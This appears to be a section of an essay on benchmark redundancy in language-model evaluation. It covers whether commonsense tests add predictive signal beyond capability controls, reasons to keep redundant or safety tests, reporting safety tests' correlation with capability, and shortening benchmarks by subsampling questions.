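### Whether the leftover signal is useful

A benchmark can be reliable and hard to predict, yet measure something irrelevant to the decision. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans examined this for tests of common sense by asking whether the tests help predict performance on other tasks once model size and general ability are known.

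Their 23 open models come from six families and have 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested every model on four commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA (social situations) and Physical IQA (everyday objects). They also used a revised version of each, with filtered or rewritten questions.

The controls were three sets from BLiMP, GPQA Diamond, and the algebra, logic and college mathematics questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Gevers and Daelemans fit a ridge regression on five model families and predicted the scores of the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. One version used only model size and the average control score, and others added the commonsense scores.

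| Task to predict | What the commonsense tests added |
|---|---|
| False Beliefs: what a character wrongly believes | Large gain (best R² 0.48) |
| TRIP: whether a story is physically possible | Large gain (best R² 0.45) |
| Presupposition: what a sentence takes for granted | Some gain (best R² 0.24) |
| Implicature: what a speaker implies | Useful on one of two scoring measures |
| Indirect requests | Useful on one of two scoring measures |
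| TimeDial: time in conversations | Useful on accuracy, the only measure used |
| CEI: a speaker's emotions | No useful prediction |
| SARC7: types of sarcasm | No useful prediction |

For CEI and SARC7, every version of the regression had a negative R² for accuracy, meaning that it did worse than predicting the same average score for every model. CEI has only 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 points, and noise may explain the negative R². Noise is a less convincing explanation for SARC7, which has about 100 questions.

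Adding commonsense scores raised R² for False Beliefs by 0.77, but the gain was this large only because the controls alone had an R² of −0.28. Nine of the 23 models are from the older Pythia and OPT families, and many of them were probably guessing on GPQA Diamond and college mathematics, which would make the controls a poor measure of general ability among weak models. The easier commonsense tests could improve the predictions just by measuring the same general ability better.

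Another analysis fits this explanation. Gevers and Daelemans removed the effects of model size, model family and the controls, then correlated each commonsense test with each task. No correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with 23 models only a strong correlation would have been.

The tests' names were also a poor guide to which tasks they predicted. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones, but across all the tests and tasks, matching pairs correlated less strongly than mismatched pairs. The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals, and one predicted much worse. WinoGrande correlated with False Beliefs at 0.88, while WinoWhat, its paraphrased version, correlated at 0.35.

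The commonsense rankings were of little use for choosing a model across the eight tasks. Models moved by about six places on average between a commonsense ranking and a task ranking based on accuracy, compared with 7.7 places between two random orders of 23 models. An evaluator should therefore check a benchmark's leftover signal against the outcome that matters, as Gevers and Daelemans did, before measuring it.

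### Reasons to keep a redundant test

Some decisions depend on a model's score rather than its rank. Suppose a developer will add safeguards to any model that scores above 65% on a test of dangerous chemistry. Scores on the test correlate at 0.9 with general capability and have a standard deviation of 15 points. Predictions from general capability would then have a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 6.5 points. A model with a predicted score of 60% would have roughly a 22% chance of scoring above the threshold. The developer should therefore run the test, even though it adds little to a ranking.

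Ren and colleagues allow for this in *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post that accompanies their study. They distinguish "diagnostic" tests, which check whether a model has reached a certain level of capability, from tests on which researchers try to improve models' scores, and they criticize only the second kind.

An evaluator who keeps a redundant test can also notice early if its correlation with other tests changes. The correlation between TruthfulQA and general ability has already changed once, and the post predicts that resistance to sycophancy, which was falling as models improved, may likewise start to rise with capability. To detect such changes, the evaluator can compare each new model's score on the test with the score expected from its other results, and investigate large differences.

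The same comparison can reveal that a model was trained on the test questions. Suppose a model scores 85% on a public science benchmark, when its other results predict 60%. If it scores 58% on a private benchmark of similar content and difficulty, it was probably trained on the public questions. This check works because models normally get similar scores on both benchmarks.

Repetition also reduces noise. For example, averaging two equally good tests of one ability, each with a reliability of 0.80, gives a reliability of 0.89. An evaluator who can run both tests therefore has a reason to merge them rather than drop one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which measures redundancy within benchmarks, notes that high redundancy does not mean low quality and can be desirable for reducing noise or covering a field thoroughly.

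### Safety tests and their correlation with capability

Ren and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a new safety test should report its correlation with general capability. This takes little extra work if the models already have scores on standard tests, and it would help readers spot possible safetywashing. They also recommend designing tests that are less correlated with capability, such as separate measures of honesty and calibration.

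To interpret the correlation, readers need the list of models and the test's reliability, because a developer could lower the figure by including models with unusual safety training, and noise lowers it too. A commenter on the post adds that the slope matters. A safety score that rises by two points between the weakest and strongest models could correlate with capability as strongly as one that rises by 40, but no developer could advertise a two-point gain as a breakthrough.

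A strong correlation with capability is, alone, a poor reason to drop a safety test. Ren and colleagues include tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. When scores are reversed so that knowing less counts as safer, these tests correlate with capability at between −0.81 and −0.88. They are among the most predictable tests in the study, but Ren and colleagues do not consider them prone to safetywashing, because a more capable model looks worse on them. Dropping them would remove a direct measure of a risk that grows with capability.

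The correlation also describes differences between models, while many safety experiments compare methods on one model. Ren and colleagues call GPQA a "construct redundancy" for capabilities when researchers use it to study scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. That criticism is fair across models, but an experiment could give non-experts the same AI assistant under two methods of supervision and compare how many GPQA questions they answer correctly. Differences between models could not explain the result, because both groups would use the same one. Ren and colleagues accept similar reasoning for the Brier score, which they consider misleading across models but potentially useful for comparing calibration methods on one model.

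### Shortening a benchmark instead of removing it

When cost is the main concern, an evaluator can often keep a benchmark and use fewer of its questions. This works if a small sample of the questions gives nearly the same scores as the full set. Such redundancy within a benchmark is different from redundancy between two benchmarks, which means that they rank models alike. A benchmark can have many redundant questions and still measure something that no other test does.

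In an extreme case of shortening, *metabench* reconstructed scores on six benchmarks from under 3% of their questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) cites several other studies in which small subsets of questions closely matched full scores or preserved rankings.

The share of tasks an evaluator can drop depends on the benchmark. Sha and Zhao looked for the smallest share of tasks that produced a ranking with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.95 with the full benchmark's ranking. It was 8% for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and 56% for BigCodeBench. The number of questions is a poor guide to redundancy, since *Qwen-Scope* found relatively little in SuperGPQA despite its 26,529 questions.

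Questions can be chosen at random or for variety. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) selects for variety by linking questions with similar meanings and then searching for the largest set in which no two are linked. This also prevents double counting within a benchmark, where a topic with many near-identical questions can dominate the score.

However, careful selection may be only slightly better than random selection. Sha and Zhao chose 100 varied tasks from SWE-bench using the weaker 60% of models, then used those tasks to rank the stronger 40%. This ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from the full benchmark, compared with 0.77 for random tasks.

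A shorter test is also noisier. Cutting GPQA Diamond from 198 questions to a random 50 would raise the standard error from 3.6 to 7.1 points for a model that gets half the questions right. Fifty questions would be too few to check a model against a safety threshold or compare similar models. They could be enough to monitor a correlation, because the evaluator is looking for large departures from the predicted score and can run the full test when one appears.
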